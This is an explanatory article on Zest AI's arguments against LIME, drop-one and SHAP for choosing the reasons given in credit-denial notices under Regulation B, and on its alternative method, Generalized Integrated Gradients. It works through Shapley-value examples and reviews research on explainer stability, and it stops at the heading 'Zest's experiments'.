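# Zest AI's critique of SHAP and LIME for explaining credit denials

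## What a lender must tell a rejected applicant, and why complex models make it difficult

Zest AI, formerly ZestFinance, sells machine-learning credit models to lenders in the United States. Since 2018 it has argued that popular ways of explaining such models give wrong or unstable reasons for rejecting an applicant. It first criticized LIME, which fits a simple linear model near one applicant, and "drop one", which removes one variable at a time. It later criticized the use of SHAP alone. Zest sells the methods it recommends instead, so it benefits when lenders accept its argument.

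The dispute matters in practice because American lenders must give reasons when they deny credit. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Lenders must give the reasons in an adverse action notice, which is also required for existing customers after certain unfavorable changes, such as the closing of an account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, sets the detailed rules under the Act in Regulation B.

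### The notice rule

A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses must either state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot satisfy the rule by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

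Most of the guidance relevant to machine learning is in the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a credit scoring system produced the denial, the lender may name only factors that system scored and may not omit any that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor even if its connection to repayment would puzzle the applicant, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile". There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to be helpful.

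A lender also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. It does not have to attach a weight or percentage to a reason either. An explainer may produce precise figures for every variable, but they affect the notice only by determining which few reasons it lists.

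Those reasons usually reach the applicant as reason codes, standard phrases that each stand for one or more of the model's variables. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes sample forms with a checklist of such phrases, including "limited credit experience" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender may not tick the nearest phrase if it does not match the factor used. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", and a lender that treats bank references and other references as distinct factors should list them separately in the notice. Modern credit models can contain several variables on missed payments alone, so a lender has to decide which of them to group under one phrase, and the grouping can change which phrase ranks first.

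According to the commentary, the regulation does not require "any one method" for choosing the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

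### Two circulars, now withdrawn

The commentary's language about points and passing marks suits an older kind of model. In May 2022 the CFPB addressed newer ones in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The CFPB said that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons for a denial, and may not use an algorithm so complex that it cannot do so. A lender cannot defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. The CFPB also said the notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to let people improve their credit or correct a mistake in the information used.

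Some lenders use post-hoc explainers, methods applied to a finished model to find which inputs produced a score. In an endnote to that circular, the CFPB observed that these explanations "approximate models" and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The endnote did not name any explainer or set a test for validation.

In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which warned lenders against relying on the sample checklist of reasons when their models use unusual data. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, the Bureau wrote, stating the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that profession matters only as a guide to future income. Likewise, a lender that cuts a credit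 line because of where a customer shops would probably have to give details such as the type of establishment, not just "purchasing history".

Neither circular appears to be in force in December 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Bureau gave general reasons: it wanted guidance only where it reduces the compliance burden, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on the old documents. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but its pages for the two circulars show no sign of a reissue. The page for Circular 2023-03 now contains only a notice that the content has been archived. The page for Circular 2022-03 is misleading because it still displays the full text without mentioning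 the withdrawal, but the National Consumer Law Center's library marks that circular as withdrawn.

Lenders' duties probably did not change much on paper. The circulars were policy statements that created no obligations of their own, and most of their content restated Regulation B and its commentary. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons still violates § 1002.9, whatever technology it uses. The endnote went further, because neither the regulation nor the commentary mentions post-hoc explainers or the need to validate them. With the circular gone, lenders have to infer the expectation that they validate explainers from the general requirement of accuracy. Enforcement has also weakened, at least at the Bureau, which announced that it would give low priority to pursuing lenders who depart from withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators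 keep their own powers.

Regulation B changed in 2026, though apparently not in its rules on notices. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes two final rules. The first, issued on April 22 from a docket opened in 2025, removed liability for policies that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives July 21 as the rule's effective date and lists only those three changes. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by congressional auditors, lists the same three. The second rule, dated May 1, reduced the data that lenders must collect and report on small-business loans. It removed the reasons for denial from that data, which is separate from the notice to the applicant.

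In a pending lawsuit, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers are challenging the April rule's changes to all three protections, as Rouzer (2026) announced on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A win would not change the notice rules. A Colorado law may matter more to rejected applicants. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reported that from January 1, 2027, banks in the state must disclose their use of AI in lending decisions, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and offer a way to correct errors. Seeing that data would not tell applicants which parts of it mattered.

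### Why a scorecard gives its reasons easily

For a traditional scorecard, finding the principal reasons is subtraction. The card awards points for each factor separately and adds them up:

total score = points for factor 1 + points for factor 2 + … + points for factor n

For example, a hypothetical scorecard has three factors and a passing score of 120, and an applicant scores 95. The table shows the results of applying both of the commentary's methods.

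| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquencies | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Utilization | 40 | 50 | 10 | 62 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 27 | 2 | 38 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 122 | 27 | 150 | 55 |

Delinquencies are missed or late payments, and utilization is the share of available credit a borrower is using. The shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between this applicant and the comparison group. No shortfall depends on the applicant's other answers, because the card scores each factor separately.

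Even here, the law allows more than one answer. The applicant's main problem is delinquencies if the lender compares them with people who just passed, and utilization if it compares them with everyone. The commentary permits both methods, and both rankings describe the card correctly. Nearly every later argument about explainers involves this choice of comparison group.

The simple scheme doesn't work for machine-learning models because they contain interactions, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. A decision tree, for example, may use utilization only for applicants with recent delinquencies, so that high utilization greatly lowers one applicant's score and has no effect on another's. Such a model has no separate number of points for utilization to compare with an average. Both of the commentary's methods start from "the applicant's score" on each factor,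 so neither can be applied as written.

For example, a model might estimate an applicant's risk of default at 10% without data on their delinquencies or utilization. Adding only the delinquencies raises the estimate to 25%, and adding only the utilization raises it to 15%. Adding both raises it to 40%. The separate effects are 15 and 5 percentage points, which account for only 20 points of the 30-point increase. The other 10 points come from the combination of the two variables, and nothing in the model determines how to divide them.

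### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing them comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a coalition should share what they earn together when each member's contribution depends on who else has joined. He proposed giving each member the average amount it adds when members join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. In a credit model, the variables replace the members and the score replaces the earnings.

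There are two orders in the small case. If delinquencies come first, they raise the risk from 10% to 25%, a contribution of 15 points, and utilization then raises it from 25% to 40%, another 15. If utilization comes first, it contributes 5 points and delinquencies contribute 25. The averages are:

- delinquencies: (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points
- utilization: (15 + 5) / 2 = 10 points

Together they account for the whole rise of 30 points, from 10% to 40%. In effect, the rule splits the 10 points of interaction equally, 5 to each variable.

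For any number of variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of variables and the sum runs over every set S of variables that does not include i, the empty set among them. The last bracket is what i adds when the variables in S are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly those variables come before i. With two variables there are only two such sets, and each gets a weight of one half, as above.

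The value function v gives the model's score when only some variables are known. In the example, its four values were given as 10, 25, 15 and 40. A real model requires all its inputs at once, so someone has to define what "not known" means before applying the formula. SHAP, the family of methods that computes or estimates Shapley values for machine-learning models, includes more than one way to define it.

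Shapley proved that the formula is the only rule that meets four conditions together: the shares add up to the total, members who contribute identically receive the same share, a member who never adds anything receives nothing, and when two games are added together, the shares add too. The formula also gives the same result for the scorecard as the commentary's first method. Suppose that the average points of applicants who just passed stand in for any factor not yet known. Each factor in the table then lowers the total by the same amount in every order, so the Shapley values are the same shortfalls of 15, 10 and 2. This match supports the formula, but only to a limited extent, because a scorecard has no interactions and can be explained without the formula.

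When variables interact, the choice of rule can change which reasons the applicant is given. If the small case also includes a short credit history, which raises the risk by 12 points regardless of the other variables, the Shapley values are 20 for delinquencies, 12 for credit history and 10 for utilization. A notice with room for two reasons would leave out utilization. But if the lender always counts delinquencies before utilization, perhaps because it considers missed payments more basic, each of those two receives 15 points and credit history still receives 12, so the notice would leave out credit history instead. Real notices have room for about four reasons, which may have to be chosen from hundreds of variables in the model.

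The difference between the two lists does not come from an error. Both use the same correct outputs of the same model, and both account for every point of the applicant's risk. An explainer can be inaccurate in the sense that Regulation B forbids, for instance by naming a variable to which the model did not respond, and a test can expose that. But no test of the model can determine whether 10 points of interaction should be split equally between the two variables or assigned entirely to one. The law does not determine this either, since it requires accurate principal reasons but gives no formula for dividing a score among variables.

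## 2018: the case against LIME and dropping one variable at a time

*Four Approaches to Explaining AI and Machine Learning* (2018), by ZestFinance's chief technology officer, Jay Budzik, compares three popular explainers with the one in ZAML, the software the company sold at the time. The comparison also served as marketing. Zest AI's *Most AI Explainability Is Snake Oil. Ours Isn't. Here's Proof* advertises a white paper that appears to contain the same comparison.

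Budzik wanted an explainer to be consistent, accurate and fast. It is consistent if the same model and inputs always produce the same explanation. Accuracy is harder to define, and the paper measures it as closeness to a value from game theory. Speed matters because developers need explanations while they build a model, as well as when a lender denies a loan.

Two of the three rivals are versions of drop one:

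- LOCO, short for "leave one column out", replaces one variable with "missing" and measures how much the score changes.
- Permutation impact replaces the variable with a randomly selected value instead.

Budzik objected that both methods ignore interactions between variables and slow down as variables are added, because they need a separate calculation for each one. He also objected that LIME, the third competing method, explains an approximation of the model, and that nobody can tell whether its settings are right.

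In February 2019, Zest AI's *Five questions to ask your AI vendor about explainability* turned these objections into questions for lenders to ask vendors. The questions were whether an explainer handles several variables at once, examines the model's internal workings, uses the final model and real data, gives the same reasons every time, and considers more than a small share of applicants. Zest advised lenders to consider another vendor if any answer was not a clear yes.

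### Dropping one variable at a time

Drop one works perfectly on a traditional scorecard. If a lender replaces an applicant's delinquency points with the average for people who just passed, the total changes by exactly the shortfall the lender should look for under Regulation B's commentary. This helps explain why lenders carried the method over to machine learning. Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) accepts that drop one is common for logistic regression, an older and simpler kind of model, but calls it inaccurate for machine learning because it "can't account for variable interactions".

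A small example shows how badly dropping one variable at a time can go wrong. Suppose a model starts from a 10% risk of default and adds 20 percentage points if the applicant has a late payment in the past year, in the past two years, or both, and another 8 points for a short credit history. An applicant who paid late six months ago and has a short history meets all three conditions, for a risk of 38%.

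| Variable | Risk after removing it | Drop one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment in past year | 38% | 0 | 10 |
| Late payment in past two years | 38% | 0 | 10 |
| Short credit history | 30% | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 8 | 28 |

Removing either late-payment variable alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the 20 points. Dropping one variable at a time therefore gives both of them zero and makes short credit history the only reason. With Shapley values, whichever late-payment variable is added first contributes 20 points and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 10. Credit history contributes 8 in any order. The late-payment variables now rank above credit history, and only the Shapley values add up to the whole 28-point rise.

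Drop one correctly shows only whether this applicant's risk would fall if one variable alone changed, but a notice must give the principal reasons for the denial. This applicant's late payment contributed 20 of the 28 points, and a notice based on drop one would leave it out. The lender could avoid the mistake here by removing both late-payment variables together, since they belong under the same reason code. That only works if the lender knows in advance which variables overlap, which is much harder with hundreds of them.

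The replacement value is also a problem. A model may treat "missing" as a sign of risk in itself, for example if people with thin credit files default more often, so LOCO doesn't necessarily compare the applicant with anyone neutral. Permutation impact can create applicants who couldn't exist. In Budzik's example, a model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. Shuffling the ratio alone produces applicants whose ratio doesn't match their debt and income, and the training data has no examples of how to score them. This objection is fair, although it may also apply to the method Zest published in 2019.

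### How LIME arrives at its reasons

LIME dates from 2016. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe the version for tables of data, the usual form in credit scoring. To explain one applicant, x, it takes four steps:

1. **Sample.** LIME invents a large number of synthetic applicants. It draws each variable at random from a bell curve fitted to the lender's data, and it draws every variable independently of the others.
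2. **Weight.** The real model, f, scores each synthetic applicant, z. LIME gives more weight to those close to x, typically with a formula such as π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / w²), where d is the distance between the two and w, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighborhood.
3. **Fit a line.** LIME picks a few variables, with the user deciding how many. On those it fits a linear model, g, that makes Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + λ Σ βⱼ² as small as possible. The first part is the weighted error and the second is a penalty that keeps the coefficients, βⱼ, small.
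4. **Read the coefficients.** Since LIME has put the variables on a common scale, it treats those with the largest coefficients as the main reasons.

The first step is random, so a second run draws different synthetic applicants and can produce a different line and different reasons. Drawing more applicants reduces this variation. A lender could also fix the random seed, the number that determines the draws, and get identical reasons every time. That would formally satisfy the consistency requirement, but another seed might still have put a different reason first.

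The kernel width is a more serious problem because larger samples don't fix it. Suppose a model adds 15 points of risk when utilization passes 80% and 1 point for each recent credit inquiry, and the applicant's utilization is 85%. In a very narrow neighborhood, almost all the weight falls on synthetic applicants above 80%, where utilization makes no difference, so inquiries come out as the main reason. A wider neighborhood includes applicants on both sides of 80%, so utilization can become the main reason. Budzik makes the general point that a small neighborhood leaves too little data, while a large one breaks the assumption that a straight line fits. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also treats the width as a heuristic choice that is hard to tune when there are many variables.

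Even a well-chosen width does not guarantee that the coefficients rank the variables correctly. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes proofs by Garreau and von Luxburg about LIME's original form, which sorts each numerical variable into bins before fitting the line. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope at the applicant, but the constant of proportionality differs between variables, so a variable with a gentler slope can receive a larger coefficient. The proofs also show that LIME's approximation error never shrinks to zero.

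Budzik illustrates a further complaint with the basketball player Kobe Bryant. An explainer that compares Bryant only with similar players will assign little importance to his height, because the others are tall too. This is a disagreement about the reference, meaning the people an applicant is compared with. The law gives Budzik some support, because both of the commentary's methods compare the applicant with an average over a whole group, not with near-identical applicants.

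A weaker argument is that LIME and drop one are inferior because they use only a model's inputs and outputs. The Shapley formula also needs only the model's outputs for different sets of variables. Looking inside a model can make the calculation far faster, but it isn't necessary for a correct result.

### The moons test

Budzik backed the argument with an experiment on a standard teaching dataset called "moons". It has 100,000 points in two interlocking crescents that no straight line can separate, and the task is to predict which crescent a point belongs to from its two coordinates. Budzik trained two models, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost and a neural network built with TensorFlow, and applied all four explainers to each. According to the paper, Zest's explainer had lower error and lower variance than the others on both models.

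LIME was also very slow on both models. Budzik wrote that on the larger datasets Zest uses in its credit work, the other three methods had all taken hours or even days, while Zest's usually took no more than a few seconds.

The accuracy results depend on Budzik's choice of "ground truth", a game-theoretic value calculated by averaging what each variable added across every combination of variables. The paper describes Zest's explainer as derived from "game theory and multivariate calculus". The test therefore shows that Zest's method matched a game-theoretic value closely and quickly. That is useful to someone who already wants such a value, but it can't show that the value is the right basis for a denial notice.

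The reference value is also hard to reconcile with Budzik's criticism of explainers that analyze "refitted and/or proxy models" instead of the final one, because computing that value meant creating a separate variation of the model for each combination of variables.

A bigger problem for lenders is that the data had only two variables. If drop one and the Shapley value use the same value function, v, they must then put the two variables in the same order. Under drop one, the first variable gets v(1,2) − v(2) and the second gets v(1,2) − v(1). The gap between them is v(1) − v(2). The Shapley values are

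φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

φ₂ = ½ [v(2) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(1)]

and φ₁ − φ₂ also equals v(1) − v(2). In the earlier example, in which delinquencies and utilization together raise the risk from 10% to 40%, drop one gives them 25 and 15 points and the Shapley value gives 20 and 10. Drop one counts the interaction twice, so its numbers are too large, but delinquencies still lead by 10.

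A denial notice lists reasons without weights, so their order matters much more than the sizes of their contributions. The failure in the late-payment example needs at least three variables, so the moons data, with only two, could not have produced it. If LOCO did misorder the variables for any points in the test, the cause must have been that its value function differed from the one behind the ground truth. That is quite possible, since LOCO fed "missing" into the finished model, while the ground truth came from separate variations of the model.

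The experiment also did not measure consistency as the paper defines it. Budzik's "variance" is how much an explainer's error varied from one data point to another, not whether a second run on the same point would give the same explanation. LOCO involves no random draws, so its explanation would be the same both times.

Budzik also left out the most obvious competitor, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee had introduced in 2017. SHAP computes or estimates the same general kind of value that served as ground truth. A good score against LIME and drop one does not show whether Zest's method was better than SHAP.

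### Independent research on stability

Academic researchers raised similar doubts about LIME. Patel (2026) recounts in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, and found that common explainers did poorly by that standard. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed in "Fooling LIME and SHAP" that a dishonest developer could exploit the synthetic data explainers create. The developer builds a model that discriminates against real people but not on the odd-looking synthetic inputs, so the explanation hides the discrimination. This strengthens Budzik's case for using real data, though it counts against some forms of SHAP as much as LIME.

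Visani and colleagues then tested LIME on 56,311 loan records from Italian lenders. They trained a tree model on 20 variables and ran LIME ten times on the same borrower, keeping seven variables per explanation. The explanations agreed when the kernel width and penalty were well chosen, but poor choices produced what the researchers call "totally different explanations" for the same person. When they used 100 variables instead of 20, LIME could not separate the important ones from the irrelevant ones, a worrying result for lenders whose models have hundreds. The researchers also warn that a stable explanation may still be far from the model's real behavior. Stability studies therefore test Budzik's consistency requirement but not accuracy. The main evidence on accuracy in credit models is a 2022 study by FinRegLab and Stanford, which Zest cites against LIME.

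More recent studies disagree about whether LIME is less stable than SHAP, partly because they test different things. Patel repeated each explanation for 120 people, using a model that predicts income from US census data. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP, although the two methods were not given equal amounts of computation. Random sampling also affects many versions of SHAP. In a German credit example in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two runs on one applicant gave top-three lists with no variable in common.

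Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, instead added 3% random noise to the numerical variables of 100 test cases from a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. They scored how stable the explanations were, with 1 meaning no change. Across four tree models, LIME scored between 0.64 and 0.79, and SHAP between 0.89 and 0.97. The study used an exact version of SHAP that involves no sampling, so part of the gap probably comes from LIME's own random sampling. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested both explainers on home-equity credit data with a neural network and found that each averaged below 0.50, its threshold for acceptable robustness.

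LIME did better in two other studies. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) gave it the best stability score on German credit data, while SHAP scored best on a separate measure of consistency. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025), Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit used four credit datasets of 1,000 to about 113,000 borrowers. They varied the share of defaulters in the training data from 1% to 30%, retrained each model 25 times at every level on fresh samples, and explained its predictions for the same 300 test applicants each time. Both explainers became less stable as defaults became rarer, but LIME's attributions generally varied less than SHAP's.

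That last result is relevant to Zest's 2019 checklist, which says explanations should stay the same if a lender rebuilds its model on the same data. Ballegeer and colleagues ran a harsher test by drawing new samples each time, but both cases raise a similar difficulty. A rebuilt model may be about as accurate but use its variables differently, and a high-fidelity explainer should then give different reasons. LIME's steadier attributions could mean that it is more reliable, or that its straight-line approximation misses real differences between the models.

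## 2019: the case against using SHAP alone, and Zest's alternative

Budzik's 2018 comparison left out SHAP, but by the next year Zest was criticizing it by name. On June 26, 2019, Douglas Merrill, Zest's founder and chief executive, testified to a House of Representatives task force on artificial intelligence that most of the methods supposed to explain machine-learning decisions "don't actually work", according to the hearing's printed record, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He cited two company documents as support, a white paper and a new essay called "Clarifying Why SHAP Shouldn't Be Used Alone".

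The printed record reproduces the essay only as scanned images. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) sets out the technical argument at length and proposes an alternative, GIG. The first author is John Merrill, and Douglas Merrill is a co-author. All five authors worked at ZestFinance, which had applied for patents on related methods.

They object that Shapley values depend on an arbitrary choice of value function, that SHAP's algorithms assume the variables are unrelated, and that its fast algorithm for tree models explains the wrong number.

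### The choice of value function

A value function is the rule for scoring an applicant when some variables are unknown. Merrill and colleagues call it a "lift" and show that one model can have many lifts, with different Shapley values. Their examples are artificial, but the problem also arises with realistic lifts.

Suppose a model ignores income and estimates a 30% risk of default for anyone with late payments and 10% for everyone else. Half of all applicants have late payments, but 80% of low-income applicants do. The lender denies a low-income applicant with late payments. When a variable is unknown, one rule averages the model's output over applicants who match on the known variables. Another averages it over the unknown variable's values among all applicants, whether or not they match on the known variables.

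| Known about the applicant | Average over matching applicants | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Low income | 26% | 20% |
| Late payments | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |
| **Shapley value of late payments** | **7 points** | **10 points** |
| **Shapley value of income** | **3 points** | **0 points** |

The matching rule gives income 3 points even though the model never uses it. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi criticized this behavior in "The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" (2020) and argued that Shapley's uniqueness proof cannot determine which version of the Shapley value to use.

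Regulation B narrows the choice for denial notices, because naming a factor the model never used would be inaccurate. The other rule avoids that error, as does Baseline Shapley, a simpler rule that fills in the unknown variables with the values of a single reference applicant. The lender still has to choose the reference, but GIG requires the same choice.

Merrill and colleagues accept that if a model can handle missing data, a natural value function is the model's score with the unknown variables marked as missing. But as with LOCO, the model may treat missing data as a sign of risk.

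### Correlated variables

The paper's second criticism is that SHAP's algorithms assume a model's variables are statistically independent. Credit data breaks this assumption because a model can include both a credit score and some of the variables used to calculate it. *Introducing Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG)* (Budzik, 2020) called both the independence assumption and the replacement of missing values with an average "non-starters in financial services".

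The objection is strongest when an algorithm is supposed to average over matching applicants but ignores correlations to save time, which makes its averages wrong. Baseline Shapley doesn't need inputs to be independent, because it doesn't estimate what an unknown value is likely to be. It scores hybrids that take some values from the applicant and the rest from the reference. Correlation still causes trouble because some hybrids could not exist, as with the shuffled debt ratios in Budzik's 2018 paper, but the arithmetic is exact and uses the model's actual outputs for those hybrids.

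### Margin space and score space

A tree model such as XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, and the sum is the model's output in margin space. A lender that wants to approve a fixed share of applicants may convert this number into a percentile, which puts it in score space.

The paper's third criticism is of TreeExplainer, SHAP's algorithm for tree models. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) made exact calculations practical. Computing time had doubled with each added variable, but with the new method it grows with the square of the trees' depth, so a model with thousands of variables takes a fraction of a second. Merrill and colleagues accept that TreeExplainer is fast and fully general in margin space, but say it gives correct Shapley values for a converted score only if the variables are independent.

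Zest argued that this could put the wrong reasons in a notice. In an article that Zest sponsored, Emerj quoted Budzik as saying that a lender who switches from margin space to score space "likely won't end up with the same factors in the top five".

That can happen, but not in the simplest case, where the lender uses one reference applicant and the variables contribute to the margin without interacting. If A adds more to the margin than B, then adding A to any set of other variables gives a higher margin, and therefore a higher percentile, than adding B to the same set. A therefore still ranks above B in the Shapley ranking.

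The order of the reasons can change if there are interactions or several reference applicants. Suppose a lender compares a denied applicant with three others. One differs only in A, which accounts for 3.0 units of margin, and the other two differ only in B, which accounts for 1.4 units each. On average, A contributes 1.0 and B 0.93. If converting to the percentile scale turns the gap of 3.0 into 0.60 and each gap of 1.4 into 0.50, A's average is 0.20 and B's is 0.33, so B replaces A as the main reason.

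This is a good argument against applying margin-space results to a converted score without checking them, but not against Shapley values themselves, which a lender can calculate in either space. In their diagram of a tree model with a converted score, Merrill and colleagues show that both GIG and Shapley can explain the result. Later versions of TreeExplainer also offer an "interventional" mode, which compares applicants with a reference group and can explain some converted outputs, such as probabilities.

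It is also unclear whether lenders should use score space to find the reasons for a denial. Every percentile cutoff corresponds to a cutoff in margin space, so a lender would reject the same people on either scale. Regulation B does not specify which scale to use.

### How Generalized Integrated Gradients works

GIG extends Integrated Gradients, a method for smooth models such as many neural networks. IG compares an applicant, x, with a reference, r, by moving along the straight line between them. At each point it measures how quickly the model's output, f, changes with each variable. The attribution of variable i is

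(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. This fails for decision trees, whose output is flat except where a variable crosses a threshold and the output jumps. The slope is zero on the flat parts and doesn't exist at the jumps.

GIG handles the jumps separately:

1. It searches the trees for their thresholds and finds where the line crosses them.
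2. Between crossings, it applies the IG formula.
3. Where the line crosses one variable's threshold, that variable receives the whole jump.
4. Where the line crosses several variables' thresholds at once, GIG divides the jump using Shapley weights, based on the model's outputs just around that point.
5. It adds up the results for each variable.

This allows GIG to explain, in score space, an ensemble that feeds the outputs of trees into a neural network. TreeExplainer cannot explain such an ensemble. Merrill and colleagues anticipate the objection that GIG is "nothing more than a clever way to merge" two existing methods. They answer that it requires much less computation than a full Shapley calculation, because in their studies only a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one threshold.

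That figure may not hold for every credit model. If a model has many yes/no variables coded as 0 and 1, with thresholds at one half, every variable that differs between the line's two endpoints crosses its threshold at the midpoint. GIG must then evaluate every combination of those variables' values, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional variable.

The line can also pass through unrealistic combinations of values. Suppose the reference has an income of $50,000, debt of $10,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.20, while the applicant has $100,000, $50,000 and 0.50. Halfway along, income is $75,000 and debt is $30,000, so the true ratio is 0.40, but the ratio variable is 0.35. No real person could have those three values. GIG is well defined for correlated variables, as Zest claims, but it can still evaluate the model on impossible inputs.

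GIG may evaluate the model on less extreme mismatches between inputs. Baseline Shapley could combine the reference's income and ratio with the applicant's debt. The ratio variable would then be 0.20 while debt divided by income is 1.00, a mismatch of 0.80, compared with 0.05 at GIG's midpoint.

### When GIG and Shapley disagree

Suppose that for each of two variables, A and B, the reference and the applicant fall on opposite sides of one tree threshold. Moving from the reference's value to the applicant's adds 2.0 to the margin for A and 1.5 for B. The lender converts a margin of 0 into a score of 0, 1.5 into 0.07, 2.0 into 0.10, and 3.5 into 0.60, where a higher score means more risk.

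Baseline Shapley averages each contribution over both orders. A contributes 0.10 if it comes first and 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53 if it comes second, an average of 0.315. B contributes 0.07 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, an average of 0.285. GIG uses only the order in which the line crosses the thresholds.

| Variable | Baseline Shapley | GIG, A crossed first | GIG, B crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|
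| A | 0.315 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.285 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the line crosses A's threshold first, the main reason is A under Baseline Shapley and B under GIG. Both methods account for the whole difference in score. If A and B were yes/no variables with thresholds at one half, the line would cross both thresholds at the same point, and GIG would give the same figures as Baseline Shapley.

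The crossing order can produce strange results. Suppose the reference has 0 for both variables and the applicant has 10 for both, with thresholds of 5 for A and 6 for B. The line crosses A's threshold at 50% of the way and B's at 60%, so B receives 0.50. If the applicant's B were 15 instead of 10, the model's output would be the same, because B has no other threshold. But the line would cross B's threshold at 40% of the way, before A's, and B's attribution would fall to 0.07. B would drop from the main reason to a minor one even though the applicant's record on B was worse. Baseline Shapley would give B 0.285 in both cases.

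GIG gives the more natural answer in other cases. For example, in a smooth model, risk might depend only on total debt and barely rise until the total approaches $40,000. If an applicant owes $30,000 on one loan and $10,000 on another, and the reference owes nothing, neither loan alone would raise the risk much. Baseline Shapley therefore divides the increase almost equally between the loans, while GIG assigns three quarters of it to the larger one.

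### The claim that GIG is the only correct method

Merrill and colleagues say that GIG is the only method that satisfies a small set of reasonable axioms, with no arbitrary choices. Budzik wrote that it is "entirely determined by mathematics". Four of the axioms adapt Shapley's conditions, which concern totals, added models, unused variables and variables that the model treats alike, to the difference between two scores. The other three are:

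- A variable with the same value for both people receives nothing.
- Swapping the applicant and the reference reverses the signs.
- Changes to the model away from the path between the two people make no difference.

As printed, these axioms contradict one another. Suppose a model adds one point for each late payment and one for each credit inquiry, and an applicant with one late payment and two inquiries is compared with a reference applicant who has none. The rules on totals, added models and unused variables require attributions of 1 for late payments and 2 for inquiries. But the two variables are interchangeable in the model, so the printed symmetry rule requires equal attributions. The original IG paper avoided this by applying symmetry only when the two variables also have equal values. The same restriction would work here, but the proof for simultaneous crossings relies on the broader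 rule and would need revision.

Once the symmetry axiom is repaired, Baseline Shapley satisfies every axiom except the last. Under that axiom, the model's response to hybrids is irrelevant because they lie off the path. There is a case for ignoring hybrids, since many are unrealistic. But doing so also makes the reasons depend on where thresholds fall along the path, which is why B's attribution fell in the example above. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a different set of axioms. Since each method can be uniquely determined by its own axioms, a lender can't use either theorem to decide which set to adopt.

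GIG's axioms also don't determine the reference. Budzik describes comparing each denied applicant with each approved one and averaging the results. Regulation B's commentary describes two averages, and the average for everyone approved is neither of them. A lender using it would therefore need to show that its reasons were substantially similar to those from one of the two. GIG is fully determined only after someone has accepted the axioms, a straight path and a reference.

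### Zest's experiments

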